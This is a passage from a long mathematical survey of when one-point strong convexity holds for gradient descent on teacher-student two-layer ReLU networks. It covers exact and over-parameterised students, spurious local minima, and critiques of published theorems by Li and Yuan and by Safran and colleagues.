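⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ θ(f(x) − f*) − (θρ/2)d²,

so that the gradient may point away from the minimum in places. If the loss also grows at least as fast as (μ/2)d² at all points below some loss level, and μ > ρ, substituting this growth into the inequality gives ⟨g, x − p⟩ ≥ (θ(μ − ρ)/2)d². One-point strong convexity thus reappears near the minimum. Khademi and Lara's example is a function that rises, dips and rises again along every ray from its minimum. It has spurious local minima along some rays and is not quasar-convex for any θ, yet the proximal method converges linearly from any starting point with a low enough loss.

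## A network with as many neurons as its teacher

When a student has as many neurons as its teacher, one-point strong convexity provably holds near the minima. The proofs assume standard Gaussian inputs z, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Most also use the population loss, which averages over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set. This averaging smooths out the kinks of the ReLU and gives the gradient a closed form.

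### One neuron

Suppose a single student neuron with weights w has to imitate a single teacher neuron with weights v. The loss is

f(w) = ½ E(max(0, ⟨w, z⟩) − max(0, ⟨v, z⟩))²,

where E is the average over z. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, derived its gradient:

∇f(w) = ½(w − v) + (1/2π)(θv − (‖v‖/‖w‖) sin θ · w),

where θ is the angle between w and v. The first term is half the gradient of a purely linear neuron, because a ReLU is active on only half of the inputs. The second term corrects for inputs on which just one of the two neurons is active. It is of order θ² near the target, so the inner product ⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ there is ½‖w − v‖² up to third-order terms, and μ is close to ½.

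Farther away the constant gets smaller. If w has the same length as v, the inner product divided by the squared distance is

½ − (θ + sin θ)/(4π),

which falls from ½ at θ = 0 to ¼ when w points the opposite way. Tian proves that the distance to v shrinks under gradient flow, the limit of GD for very small steps, from any start in the ball ‖w − v‖ < ‖v‖. Evaluating the formula over this ball shows that one-point strong convexity holds there with μ = ¼.

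The origin lies on the ball's boundary, and the gradient is discontinuous there. To start inside the ball without knowing v, Tian samples w from a very small ball around the origin. At that scale the large ball's boundary is nearly flat, so almost half of the samples land inside, and the probability of success is at least (1 − ε)/2 if the sampling radius is at most about ε√(2π/d)‖v‖. The true probability is higher, because the inner product is positive at every w other than 0 and v. However, the ratio of the inner product to the squared distance from v has no positive lower bound over all such w. At w = −rv the gradient is w/2 and the ratio is r/(2(1 + r)), which goes to 0 as r does.

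The Gaussian assumption matters even for one neuron. Safran and colleagues cite Yehudai and Shamir's result that gradient methods fail to learn a single neuron for some activation functions and input distributions. Yehudai and Shamir point out in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) that a non-standard algorithm called Isotron learns a single neuron under minimal assumptions, so the failure is due to the gradient methods.

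### Several neurons

With k neurons whose outputs the network adds up, Tian's formula gives the gradient with respect to the weights w_j of neuron j:

∇_j f = (1/2π) Σ_i [(π − θ_ij)w_i + ‖w_i‖ sin θ_ij ŵ_j] − (1/2π) Σ_i [(π − φ_ij)v_i + ‖v_i‖ sin φ_ij ŵ_j].

Here ŵ_j is w_j scaled to length 1, θ_ij is the angle between w_i and w_j, and φ_ij is the angle between the teacher's v_i and w_j. Each neuron's gradient depends on all the other neurons, and Tian reports that the one-neuron argument is inconclusive in this case.

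Symmetry between neurons is part of the difficulty. If all student neurons start with the same weights, they have the same gradient and never separate. For two student neurons and a teacher whose weight vectors v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular and of length 1, Tian's theorem implies that both student neurons end up at about 0.534(v₁ + v₂), which is a saddle point. He also proves that, from certain starting points that break the symmetry even slightly, the student converges to the teacher's weights or a permutation of them.

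### The identity matrix

Li and Yuan break the symmetry by adding a fixed identity matrix to the weights. Their network has d inputs and d neurons, and neuron i has the weight vector e_i + w_i, where e_i is the i-th unit vector and w_i is the i-th column of a trainable matrix W. The teacher has the same form with a matrix W*, and the loss is

L(W) = E(Σ_i max(0, ⟨e_i + w_i, z⟩) − Σ_i max(0, ⟨e_i + w_i*, z⟩))².

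With the identity added, swapping two columns of W changes the function, because each column is added to a different unit vector. Li and Yuan therefore call the global minimum unique, but it is unique only near W = 0. Adding the identity only shifts the origin of the parameter space, so the permuted minima still exist. For W* = 0, swapping neurons 1 and 2 gives the matrix with w₁ = e₂ − e₁ and w₂ = e₁ − e₂. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, is 2. Li and Yuan's theorem covers only matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1/100, which are far from any permuted copy.

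So the identity helps by giving gradient descent a better starting point. Li and Yuan remark that the network without the identity is "essentially the same network with different initialization".

### Phase I: the gradient can point the wrong way

Even with the identity, L is not one-point strongly convex around W* throughout this region. The obstacle is the potential function

g = Σ_i (‖e_i + w_i*‖ − ‖e_i + w_i‖),

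the total length of the teacher's weight vectors minus that of the student's. When the neurons are nearly perpendicular, the sines in the gradient formula are close to 1, and the terms containing them add up to a push of strength roughly g along each neuron's own direction. If g is positive, GD therefore lengthens every neuron, including those that are already long enough.

This can move the weights away from W*. Suppose W* = 0 and each student neuron is (1 − a)e_i plus a sideways part of length s, with a and s small. Its length is about 1 − a + s²/2, so g ≈ d(a − s²/2). Lengthening a neuron increases the part along e_i, which is too short, but also the sideways part, which should be zero, so it brings the neuron closer to e_i only if a > s². For a between s²/2 and s², g is positive and the resulting push moves every neuron away from its target. Summed over the neurons, this contributes a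 negative amount of order d²s⁴ to the inner product. If the sideways parts roughly cancel in the sum, the remaining terms contribute a positive amount of order ds². The inner product is therefore negative once ds² is large enough, and gradient descent then moves the weights away from W*.

Li and Yuan show that SGD removes the problem by itself, because g shrinks quickly. They cannot prove this from g alone, so they also track the sum of the columns of W* − W. Both quantities contract at a rate proportional to ηd per step, apart from small terms that couple them. The resulting two-phase theorem assumes d ≥ 100, initial and target matrices with spectral norms below a small unspecified constant, and gradient noise of at most γ², where γ ≤ 1/100 is another constant.

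- **Phase I.** For a step size η of at most about 1/(36d²), |g| falls by a factor of 1 − 0.5ηd or better at every step until it is at most 197γ². This takes at most 1/(16η) steps.
- **Phase II.** From then on, |g| ≤ 0.1 and the spectral norm of W is at most 1/100. Under these conditions

⟨−∇L(W), W* − W⟩ > 0.03‖W* − W‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the matrix read as one long vector.

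The region of phase II is not a Euclidean ball, so Li and Yuan prove separately that the spectral norm and g stay small for the rest of the run.

### Phase II: where the 0.03 comes from

The proof expands the angles in the gradient around 90 degrees. The constant part of the expansion treats all neurons as perpendicular, the first-order part is linear in the cosines between them, and a remainder collects the higher orders. Li and Yuan bound the contribution of each part to the inner product. With γ = 1/100 and g = 0.1 their bounds are:

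| Part of the gradient | Contribution, as a multiple of ‖W* − W‖² |
|---|---|
| Constant part, without g | at least 1.550 |
| First-order part | at least −1.380 |
| Higher-order part | at least −0.085 |
| Push from g | at least −0.052 |
| Total | at least 0.033 |

To bound the higher-order part, Li and Yuan expand the difference between the teacher's angle and the student's, because the remainder of that difference goes to zero as W approaches W*. Separate bounds on each angle's remainder would not vanish at W*, because the teacher's neurons may not be perpendicular, so the student's need not become perpendicular as they approach them.

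The total is 2% of the constant part, so the proof has little slack. If g were 0.17 instead of 0.1, these bounds would not give a positive constant. The value 0.03 also depends on the scale of the loss. Li and Yuan's gradient formula lacks a factor of 1/π that follows from Tian's formula, so for L as defined above the constant is 0.03/π, or about 0.0095. This changes the appropriate step size but not the argument.

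Once phase II begins, the SGD lemma from the first section applies, and the squared error after T steps is of order d³ log T/T. The bound is polynomial, but its constants are poor. For d = 100 and γ = 1/100, it takes about two billion steps for the bound to fall below the squared diameter that Li and Yuan use for the region.

The assumptions are also stricter than they look. Li and Yuan note that standard initialisation, with random entries of order 1/√d, gives a spectral norm of constant order, as the theorem requires. But independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 1/√d give a norm of about 2, at least 200 times what the theorem allows. Li and Yuan expect the analysis to extend to other rotationally symmetric inputs, and to Gaussian inputs with covariance close to the identity.

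### Simulations

Li and Yuan checked the two phases with W* = 0 as the target. They started from a 1500 × 1500 matrix W with spectral norm 0.15 and Euclidean norm 5, built so that the gradient at first pointed the wrong way, and ran SGD with batches of 300 and a step size of 0.0001. The inner product with the direction of the target was negative at first and turned positive after about 15 steps, while g fell and the distance to the target hardly changed. The inner product then stayed positive and the distance slowly decreased.

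A second experiment tested the effect of the starting point. It used 100 inputs and a fixed teacher matrix with a spectral norm of 0.6, far outside the range of the theorem. The student with the identity converged to W* from all five random starts. The student without it, trained on the outputs of a teacher that also lacked the identity, did not converge to the teacher's weights, and its error stayed above zero. A deeper network with three blocks of 500 neurons each reached a lower training error than the student without the identity but a higher test error.

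The student doesn't need a random start because the identity already distinguishes the neurons. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Li and Yuan trained a five-block network with identity connections from all-zero weights and got a test error of 1.28%, against 1.27% from a random start. Training from all-zero weights failed without the identity connections.

Li and Yuan checked whether a network restricted to small W is too weak to be useful by using their two-layer model to separate pairs of MNIST digits. The training error, averaged over the 45 pairs, was 34% with W = 0 and 14% when W had a spectral norm of 0.6. Moderately small matrices are therefore useful, but the result gives little evidence about matrices with norms below 1/100.

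### Curvature without the identity

Safran and colleagues study the plain network, without the identity, for a teacher whose weight vectors v₁, …, v_k are perpendicular and have length 1. A student with k neurons then has exactly k! global minima, one for each way of matching student neurons to teacher neurons. All of them are isolated. At each one, Safran and colleagues prove, the Hessian has no eigenvalue below

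¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.09.

By continuity the loss is strongly convex, and therefore one-point strongly convex, in some neighbourhood of each minimum.

A direct calculation shows where this number comes from. Take the loss with a factor of ½, as for the single neuron, and move each neuron i away from the minimum w_i = v_i in a direction u_i. Write a_ij = ⟨u_i, v_j⟩. Two perpendicular neurons are both active on a quarter of the inputs, and the second derivative works out as

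¼‖Σ_i u_i‖² + ¼ Σ_i ‖u_i‖² + (1/2π)[(Σ_i a_ii)² − Σ_i a_ii² + Σ_{i≠j} a_ij a_ji].

The product a_ij a_ji is at least −½(a_ij² + a_ji²), so the square bracket is at least −Σ_ij a_ij², which is at least −Σ_i ‖u_i‖². Dropping the first term leaves (¼ − 1/(2π)) Σ_i ‖u_i‖². Equality holds when neuron 1 moves along v₁ + v₂, neuron 2 moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the other neurons don't move. The loss that Safran and colleagues use has no factor of ½, so its curvature is twice as large, which makes it at least twice their lower bound.

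The same expression shows that wider networks are worse conditioned. If all k neurons move in the same direction, perpendicular to the teacher's vectors, the curvature is (k + 1)/4 per unit of squared distance. So L/μ is at least about 2.75(k + 1) near a minimum, and the number of steps in the convergence bounds grows at least in proportion to the width.

At W* = 0 this setting is the same as Li and Yuan's. Safran and colleagues' constant is about ten times larger than 0.0095, but it holds only at the minimum and in a neighbourhood of unknown size. Li and Yuan's constant holds in an explicit region, and they prove that SGD reaches that region.

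### How large the neighbourhood is

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, had already proved local strong convexity for a wider class of networks. The teacher's weight vectors only have to be linearly independent, and the output may add some neurons and subtract others. For an activation function φ and a standard normal variable t, they define

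α_q = E[φ′(σt)t^q] and β_q = E[φ′(σt)²t^q],

where σ is a scale parameter, and require the smallest of three quantities to be positive:

β₀ − α₀² − α₁², β₂ − α₁² − α₂² and α₀α₂ − α₁².

This minimum, called ρ, measures how nonlinear the activation is. For a linear function ρ is 0, since a sum of linear neurons depends only on the sum of their weight vectors, which doesn't determine the individual vectors. For the ReLU all three quantities equal ¼ − 1/(2π), the same number as in Safran and colleagues' theorem.

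Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, give an explicit radius for a classification problem. The label is 0 or 1, and the teacher's output, an average of K sigmoid neurons, is the probability of a 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With high probability it is strongly convex in a ball around the teacher's weights of radius

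r = (c/√K) · ρ/(κ²λ),

where c is a constant and ρ, defined almost as above, depends on the sigmoid and the teacher's smallest singular value. The singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_K of the teacher's weight matrix determine the other two quantities: κ is σ₁/σ_K, and λ is the product of all the ratios σ_i/σ_K.

For a teacher with perpendicular vectors of equal length, κ = λ = 1 and the radius shrinks only as 1/√K. But λ can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If nine of ten singular values are twice the smallest, λ = 512 and κ² = 4, so the radius is about 2,000 times smaller than in the perpendicular case with the same ρ. The number of training examples the theorem requires grows with the square of κ²λ/ρ.

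With random labels, the teacher's weights are also no longer a stationary point of the training loss, so the reference point for GD has to be a nearby minimiser. Fu and colleagues prove that the ball contains such a minimiser, at a distance of order √(d log n/n) from the teacher's weights for n examples, and that GD converges to it linearly.

Their result holds at all points of the ball simultaneously for one training set, whereas Zhong and colleagues' bound holds with high probability at any point chosen independently of the data. After one step of GD the iterate depends on the data, so Zhong and colleagues' convergence proof uses a fresh batch of examples for every step.

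### Reaching the neighbourhood with tensors

To start inside such a small ball, Zhong and colleagues estimate the teacher's weights from moments of the data. Their method has three steps:

1. Average the label y times the matrix zzᵀ − I over the examples. For Gaussian inputs the expected value is a weighted sum of the matrices v̂_i v̂_iᵀ, where v̂_i is the direction of v_i. Its main eigenvectors span the same subspace as the teacher's weight vectors.
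2. Form a similar moment of third order, a three-dimensional array of numbers called a tensor, and project it onto that subspace. Decomposing the small tensor gives each direction v̂_i up to its sign. For the ReLU the third-order moment is zero, so the method takes the fourth-order one and contracts it with a random vector.
3. Solve a linear system for the signs and lengths.

The estimate only has to fall within the strongly convex region, and gradient descent then refines it. The number of examples needed therefore grows only linearly with the input dimension d and logarithmically with the required precision.

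This completely guarantees recovery of the teacher's weights from data, but not for the ReLU. Zhong and colleagues prove that GD converges only for smooth activations, and their tensor initialisation also requires the activation to be homogeneous, meaning that scaling the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. The squared ReLU satisfies both requirements. Fu and colleagues replace homogeneity with a milder condition that the sigmoid meets. For the ReLU, they cite a later result that GD after tensor initialisation converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the teacher's weights.

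The moments in step 1 have this form only because the inputs are Gaussian, so the method requires knowing the input distribution. Li and Yuan's approach does not need this preparatory step, but it assumes that the teacher is close to the identity.

### Why the condition cannot hold globally

A region of one-point strong convexity has no second stationary point, so it can contain only one of the k! minima and none of the saddle points between them. For two neurons with perpendicular teacher weights, Tian's saddle at w₁ = w₂ ≈ 0.534(v₁ + v₂) is at distance 1.002 from the minimum w₁ = v₁, w₂ = v₂, and the minimum with v₁ and v₂ swapped is at distance 2. A ball around the first minimum on which the condition holds can therefore reach only about halfway to the second.

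Choosing the nearest minimum as the reference point, as in the restricted secant inequality, does not help, because the saddle is equally far from both minima and the gradient there is zero.

### Bad local minima

These restrictions matter because, from six neurons on, there are local minima with a positive loss besides the k! equivalent minima that give a perfect student. Safran and Shamir (2017) proved this in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* for every width from 6 to 20, with perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1.

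Safran and Shamir's proof starts from numerical runs. GD from random weights sometimes stopped at a point with a clearly positive loss, a gradient close to zero and a Hessian whose eigenvalues were all well above zero. If the third derivatives are bounded, there must be an exact local minimum very near such a point. The positive curvature outweighs the small gradient in a Taylor expansion, so the loss is higher on a small sphere around the point than at its centre, and the minimum over the enclosed ball lies in the interior. They verified the inequalities with high-precision arithmetic and found that the minimum was within 0.000002 of the stopping point in every case. With fewer than six neurons, GD always seemed to reach a global minimum.

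The bad minima also occur in higher-dimensional input spaces. When the dimension is high, they exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights, because random vectors are then almost perpendicular.

The Hessian at these points is positive definite, so the loss is also one-point strongly convex around each bad minimum, and GD that comes close enough converges to it. Proving that the reference point is a good minimum therefore requires a separate argument.

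Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain that these minima arise when some student neurons point away from the teacher vectors they should match. The other neurons compensate for the resulting error until the gradient vanishes, so GD does not turn the misaligned neurons round. The minima form families according to the number of misaligned neurons, and each family has its own loss value. When Huang and colleagues perturbed the weights slightly, GD returned to the same minimum.

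In simulations of gradient flow from 10,000 random starts, with 17 neurons each in the student and teacher, only 13% of runs reached a global minimum. Another 28% ended with one misaligned neuron, 29% with two, 19% with three and 8% with four. Adding one student neuron raised the success rate to 59%. The loss values that Huang and colleagues calculated for these families of minima match the simulations. However, the calculation assumes that all misaligned neurons behave alike, as do all aligned ones, so it does not prove that no other minima exist.

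The teacher's weights also affect how often GD fails. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) compared teachers whose weight vectors point in very different directions with teachers whose weight vectors lie in a narrow cone. Their networks also have biases and trainable output weights. Students of the same width as the teacher succeeded most often when the teacher's weight vectors were spread out and least often when they lay in a narrow cone. They succeeded less often as the number of teacher neurons grew and more often as the input dimension grew.

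Many of the failures with narrow teachers happened because neurons moved past the edge of the data, where they are active on all examples or none. Gaussian inputs have no such edge in the population setting, so the theorems above do not cover this kind of failure.

Sandbrink and colleagues mapped the whole loss landscape for two neurons without biases, assuming unlimited Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal. There are no bad local minima if the teacher adds its two neurons' outputs, but there are some if it subtracts one from the other. In these minima, both student neurons approximate the same teacher neuron. GD converges to them less often when the angle between the teacher's weight vectors is larger. Nobody has such a map for wider networks, and Huang and colleagues list the size of each minimum's basin of attraction among the open questions.

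## A network with more neurons than its teacher: where the condition fails

Extra neurons make training succeed more often. Safran and colleagues recount earlier experiments in which GD found far fewer bad local minima when the student had one more neuron than its teacher. When the student had two more, GD never ended in a bad local minimum, for students of up to 20 neurons. But extra neurons also destroy one-point strong convexity around the good minima.

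The setting is the same as before: Gaussian inputs z, and k perpendicular teacher vectors v₁, …, v_k of length 1. The student now has n > k neurons, so it is over-parameterised in the mild sense, and the loss is

F(w₁, …, w_n) = E(Σ_i max(0, ⟨w_i, z⟩) − Σ_j max(0, ⟨v_j, z⟩))²,

without a factor of ½.

### The minima join up

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So two student neurons with weights αv and (1 − α)v together compute the same function as one teacher neuron with weights v, for every α between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Safran and colleagues states that all global minima have this form. Each student neuron is a non-negative multiple of one teacher vector, and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to 1.

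The proof needs only a few test inputs. The loss is zero only if student and teacher agree on every input, because if they disagree at one input, by continuity they disagree on a region of positive probability. We choose coordinates in which v_j is the j-th unit vector.

- At the input −v_j the teacher outputs 0, so no student neuron can have a negative j-th coordinate.
- At v_j the teacher outputs 1, so the j-th coordinates of the student neurons add up to 1.
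- Suppose some student neuron had two positive coordinates, p in the first place and q in the second. At the input (1, −p/q, 0, …, 0) the teacher outputs 1. This neuron outputs 0 there, and the others output at most 1 − p in total, so the student falls short.

If the input space has additional dimensions, the teacher's output does not depend on them, and the same kind of test shows that the student's weights in those dimensions are zero.

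A student with exactly k neurons has k! isolated global minima, and adding one spare neuron connects them all. To swap neurons 1 and 2, the student can gradually shift v₁ from neuron 1 to the spare, then v₂ from neuron 2 to neuron 1, then v₁ from the spare to neuron 2, and the loss stays at zero throughout. For two teacher neurons and three student neurons, the global minima form a closed hexagon, and at each of its six corners one student neuron has zero weights. In general, with k teacher neurons and n student neurons, the set of global minima has dimension n − k.

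One-point strong convexity therefore fails in every full neighbourhood of every global minimum x*, because other global minima lie arbitrarily close.

### Excluding movement along the split

GD doesn't need to reach one particular minimum, so we could test the condition only in directions that lead away from the whole set of minima. Safran and colleagues do this with an ε-orthogonal neighbourhood of x*, in which each neuron may move by at most ε and only at right angles to its own weight vector at x*. Changing α in a pair of neurons αv and (1 − α)v moves both along v, so the restriction excludes it.

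For some functions this is enough. Safran and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = x²y², whose minima form the two coordinate axes. The function is not convex near any of its minima. At the minimum (0, y₀), the orthogonal displacements are (x, 0), and their inner product with the gradient is 2x²y₀². One-point strong convexity therefore holds in the orthogonal neighbourhood with μ = 2y₀², except at the origin, where y₀ = 0. The PL condition also holds near every minimum except the origin, because ½‖∇f‖² = 2(x² + y²)f.

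The network's loss is worse than this, and two student neurons for one teacher neuron are enough to see why.

### Two neurons for one teacher neuron

Let the teacher be a single vector v of length 1 and take the even split w₁ = w₂ = v/2 as the reference point x*. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and move the two neurons in opposite directions:

w₁ = v/2 + εu, w₂ = v/2 − εu.

Let s = ⟨v, z⟩ and t = ⟨u, z⟩, which are independent standard normal variables. The student outputs max(0, s/2 + εt) + max(0, s/2 − εt), and the teacher outputs max(0, s).

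If |s| > 2ε|t|, both student neurons are active or neither is. Then the two displacements cancel in the sum and the student's output is exactly right. If |s| < 2ε|t|, exactly one student neuron is active, and the output is too high by ε|t| − |s|/2. So

F = E[max(0, ε|t| − |s|/2)²].

For small ε only values of s near 0 contribute, and the density of s there is about 1/√(2π). With t fixed, integrating the squared error over s gives (4/3)ε³|t|³. The mean of |t|³ is 2√(2/π), so to leading order

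F ≈ (1/√(2π)) · (4/3) · 2√(2/π) · ε³ = 8ε³/(3π).

The other quantities follow from this one:

- The displacement from x* is proportional to ε, so its inner product with the gradient is ε · dF/dε ≈ 8ε³/π.
- The squared distance to x* is 2ε². The ratio that would have to stay above μ is therefore 4ε/π, which goes to 0 with ε.
- By symmetry the gradient is parallel to the displacement, so its length is 8ε³/π divided by √2ε, or 4√2ε²/π. Half its square is 16ε⁴/π², and dividing by the loss gives a PL ratio of 6ε/π. This also goes to 0.

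If both neurons move the same way, to v/2 + εu, they act as one neuron with weights v + 2εu. A single neuron near its target has a loss of about half its squared distance from the target, which here is ½(2ε)² = 2ε². The inner product is then 4ε² and the ratio is 2.

Both cases also have exact formulas. For opposite displacements, integrating in polar coordinates gives

F = [(½ + 2ε²) arctan 2ε − ε]/π,

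and the one-point ratio is exactly (2/π) arctan 2ε.

| ε | Loss, opposite moves | One-point ratio, opposite moves | PL ratio, opposite moves | One-point ratio, same move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.126 | 0.188 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0127 | 0.0191 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00127 | 0.00191 | 2.00 |

The exact ratio reflects how often exactly one of the two student neurons is active. This happens on a fraction (2 arctan 2ε)/π of inputs, which is the angle between the neurons divided by π. The neurons' displacement affects the output only on those inputs. As the neurons approach each other, such inputs become rarer, and the pull towards x* weakens faster than the distance to it shrinks.

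The condition fails at these points because the gradient's norm is of order ε², while the condition requires order ε. The alignment cosine is 1, so a gradient step still moves straight towards x*.

Taking the nearest minimiser as the reference point doesn't help either, because x* is already the nearest. Any other minimiser (αv, (1 − α)v) is farther away, at squared distance 2ε² + 2(α − ½)². The restricted secant inequality therefore fails too. Quadratic growth also fails, since the loss is of order ε³ and the squared distance is of order ε². The inner product is about three times the loss, so inequalities that compare those two quantities, such as the aiming condition, still hold at these points.

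The network differs from x²y² in its Hessian at x*. For small displacements g₁ and g₂ of the two neurons, the loss is ½‖g₁ + g₂‖² to second order. This term vanishes when g₁ = −g₂, so the Hessian has d flat directions, where d is the input dimension. Only one of them runs along the set of minima. In the other d − 1, the loss rises as the cube of the distance. By contrast, x²y² has only one flat direction at each minimum away from the crossing point, and it runs along the set of minima.

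### Theorems 3, 4 and 5

Safran and colleagues prove these failures for every n > k, at every global minimum where no student neuron is zero. (At a zero neuron F is not differentiable.)

| Theorem | Property refuted | Version | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Local convexity | Hessian without negative eigenvalues | Every full neighbourhood |
| 4 | One-point strong convexity | Hessian form | Every ε-orthogonal neighbourhood |
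| 5 | PL condition | The usual inequality | Every ε-orthogonal neighbourhood |

Theorem 3 needs a different point from the one above, with both student neurons tilted the same way, to w₁ = w₂ = (v + εu)/2. Suppose the neurons then move apart by a much smaller distance δ, at right angles to their common direction and in the plane of v and u. This raises the student's output slightly on inputs close to the boundary where the neurons switch on. On that boundary the tilted student outputs 0, while the teacher's output is positive on half of it. The rise therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, and the loss falls by about 4εδ²/π, so the Hessian at the tilted point has a curvature of about −4ε/π in this direction. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, every neighbourhood of the minimum contains such points.

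**Theorem 4** uses opposite displacements, as in the two-neuron calculation, and shows that the curvature along the displacement is of order ε. This refutes only the Hessian form of the definition, but here the weaker gradient form fails as well. With more than k neurons and none of them zero, at least two must share a teacher vector, say as α₁v and α₂v. If we move these two by εu and −εu and leave the rest alone, the other neurons' contributions cancel against the teacher's. The calculation then goes through as before and gives a gradient ratio of

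(ε/π)(1/α₁ + 1/α₂)

to leading order, which equals 4ε/π for an even split.

Theorem 5 uses the same point. The published proof gives the loss as order ε and bounds the squared gradient by order ε². The correct orders are ε³ and ε⁴, as the two-neuron case shows. The PL ratio is of order ε either way, so the theorem still holds.

### Most directions are good

The bad displacements are special, because the movements of neurons that share a teacher vector have to cancel. Theorem 6 makes this precise for n = mk student neurons, with m neurons equal to v_i/m for each teacher vector v_i. Let g_ij be the displacement of the j-th neuron in group i, g_i the sum of the displacements in the group, and g the sum over all groups. In an ε-orthogonal neighbourhood of this minimum x*, the Hessian H at x satisfies

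(x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*) ≥ ½(‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σ_i ‖g_i‖²) − O(ε^2.5).

Safran and colleagues print ¼ in place of ½, because their formula for the Hessian belongs to half the loss.

The reason is the same as in the two-neuron case. At x* all neurons in a group are active on the same inputs, so to first order only the sum of their displacements affects the output. The network then behaves like an exactly parameterised one whose i-th neuron has moved by g_i, and the bound is the curvature bound for that network. The error term covers inputs on which neurons of the same group disagree. Its exponent is conservative because the proof bounds the angles between such neurons by order √ε. In an orthogonal neighbourhood these angles are of order ε, which reduces the error to order ε³.

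Safran and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three cases. Dividing by the squared distance, and leaving out an error of order √ε, they come to the following for F:

- **One neuron per teacher neuron (m = 1).** The ratio is at least ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18, in agreement with the strong convexity of the exactly parameterised loss.
- **All neurons in a group move together.** The ratio is at least m(½ − 1/π). With ten neurons per group this is about 1.8, so extra neurons increase the curvature in these directions.
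- **The displacements in each group add up to zero.** The bound is zero, and the actual ratio vanishes with ε. (The paper prints this condition for the weights themselves, but near x* the weights in group i add up to about v_i.)

If every neuron moves in an independent random direction in a high-dimensional space, the cross terms are small, and ‖g‖² and Σ‖g_i‖² are both close to the total squared displacement. The bound is then about 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68 regardless of the number of neurons, so in this sense the condition holds in most directions. Safran and colleagues note that the theorem extends to other minima without zero neurons, with an error term that grows as the shortest neuron gets shorter.

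The directions that arise during GD are not random, however. A run that starts in a good direction drifts into the bad ones, because GD shrinks a displacement that both neurons share faster than it shrinks an opposite displacement. In the two-neuron case with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies a shared displacement by about 0.8 and an opposite displacement of 0.05 by about 0.994. After twenty steps, about 1% of the shared part remains, compared with almost 90% of the opposite part.

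### The conjecture

An error of order ε^2.5 is small beside a squared distance of order ε², but where the main term vanishes it decides the sign. Safran and colleagues conjecture that it never hurts. Conjecture 1 states that

(x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*) ≥ ¼(‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σ_i ‖g_i‖²)

holds without an error term, and in a full neighbourhood of every global minimum, as long as no neuron is zero.

They tested the inequality with 5, 10 and 20 teacher neurons and groups of 2, 5 and 10 student neurons. For each combination they drew 1,000 random displacements with a variance of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. They also tried adversarial samples, in which they changed one neuron in each group so that the group's displacements cancelled. The left side of the inequality was larger than the right in every sample. The smallest curvature was about 80 to 3,700 times smaller among the adversarial samples than among the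 random ones, as one would expect from the theorem.

The test is weaker than it looks, because random samples rarely come near the directions in which the bound is tight. The conjecture would be false with ½ in place of ¼, the constant that Theorem 6 gives for F. A counterexample with two teacher neurons and two student neurons is w₁ = v₁ + av₂ and w₂ = v₂ − av₁, for small positive a. With ½, both sides equal 2(1 − 1/π)a² to leading order, and the next term makes the left side smaller by about 4a³/π. With ¼, the left side is about twice the right side, so the example does not refute the conjecture as printed, but any proof will have to use the fact that the constant is smaller than ½.

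### Perturbed gradient descent

Even if the conjecture is true, the lower bound is zero at some points away from x*, so the usual convergence proof doesn't apply. Safran and colleagues therefore use perturbed GD, which at every iteration takes a gradient step and adds the same random vector, of length about α, to every neuron.

Theorem 7 applies to any function of n weight vectors that, near a global minimum x*, is twice differentiable, has an L-Lipschitz gradient, and has curvature of at least λ‖g‖² along the displacement from x*, for some λ > 0. For a chosen accuracy δ, if the noise level is α = δ/(4n) and the step size η is below λδ²/(64L²), the iterates come within a squared distance δ of x*, with high probability if the input dimension is large. The proof shows that a gradient step makes progress whenever g is not too small. If g is close to zero, the shared noise makes it larger, and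 a gradient step then makes progress.

The third assumption is essentially Conjecture 1, which would give λ = ¼. Theorem 6 does not establish the assumption, because it has an error term and covers only orthogonal displacements. So Theorem 7 guarantees nothing about the ReLU network unless someone proves the conjecture or a similar bound.

The theorem also fails as stated. The function ½‖w₁ + w₂ − v‖², with x* = (v/2, v/2), satisfies all the assumptions with λ = 1 and L = 2. Its two weight vectors always have the same gradient and receive the same noise, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run that starts at (v/2 + ρu, v/2 − ρu) therefore stays at least √2ρ away from x*. Safran and colleagues suggest that separate noise for each neuron might give better guarantees, but in this example it would only turn w₁ − w₂ into a random walk.

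The proof has a gap because it counts the progress a gradient step makes from the perturbed point, but not the distance that the perturbation adds. With the prescribed values, the noise adds about δ²/(16n) to the squared distance per iteration on average. The assumptions force L to be at least nλ, so within distance 1 of x* a gradient step removes at most δ²/(32n), which is at most about half of what the noise adds.

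*Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) cites Safran and colleagues as having shown that one-point strong convexity holds with high probability along the path of perturbed GD on over-parameterised ReLU networks. But Theorem 7 assumes this condition and does not prove it for those networks. Elsewhere, Mohtashami and colleagues correctly describe the finding as a condition that holds in "most but not all directions". *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the 2020 version of Safran and colleagues' paper does not show that GD can reach the optimal solution. The version with Theorem 7 does not show this for the ReLU network either.

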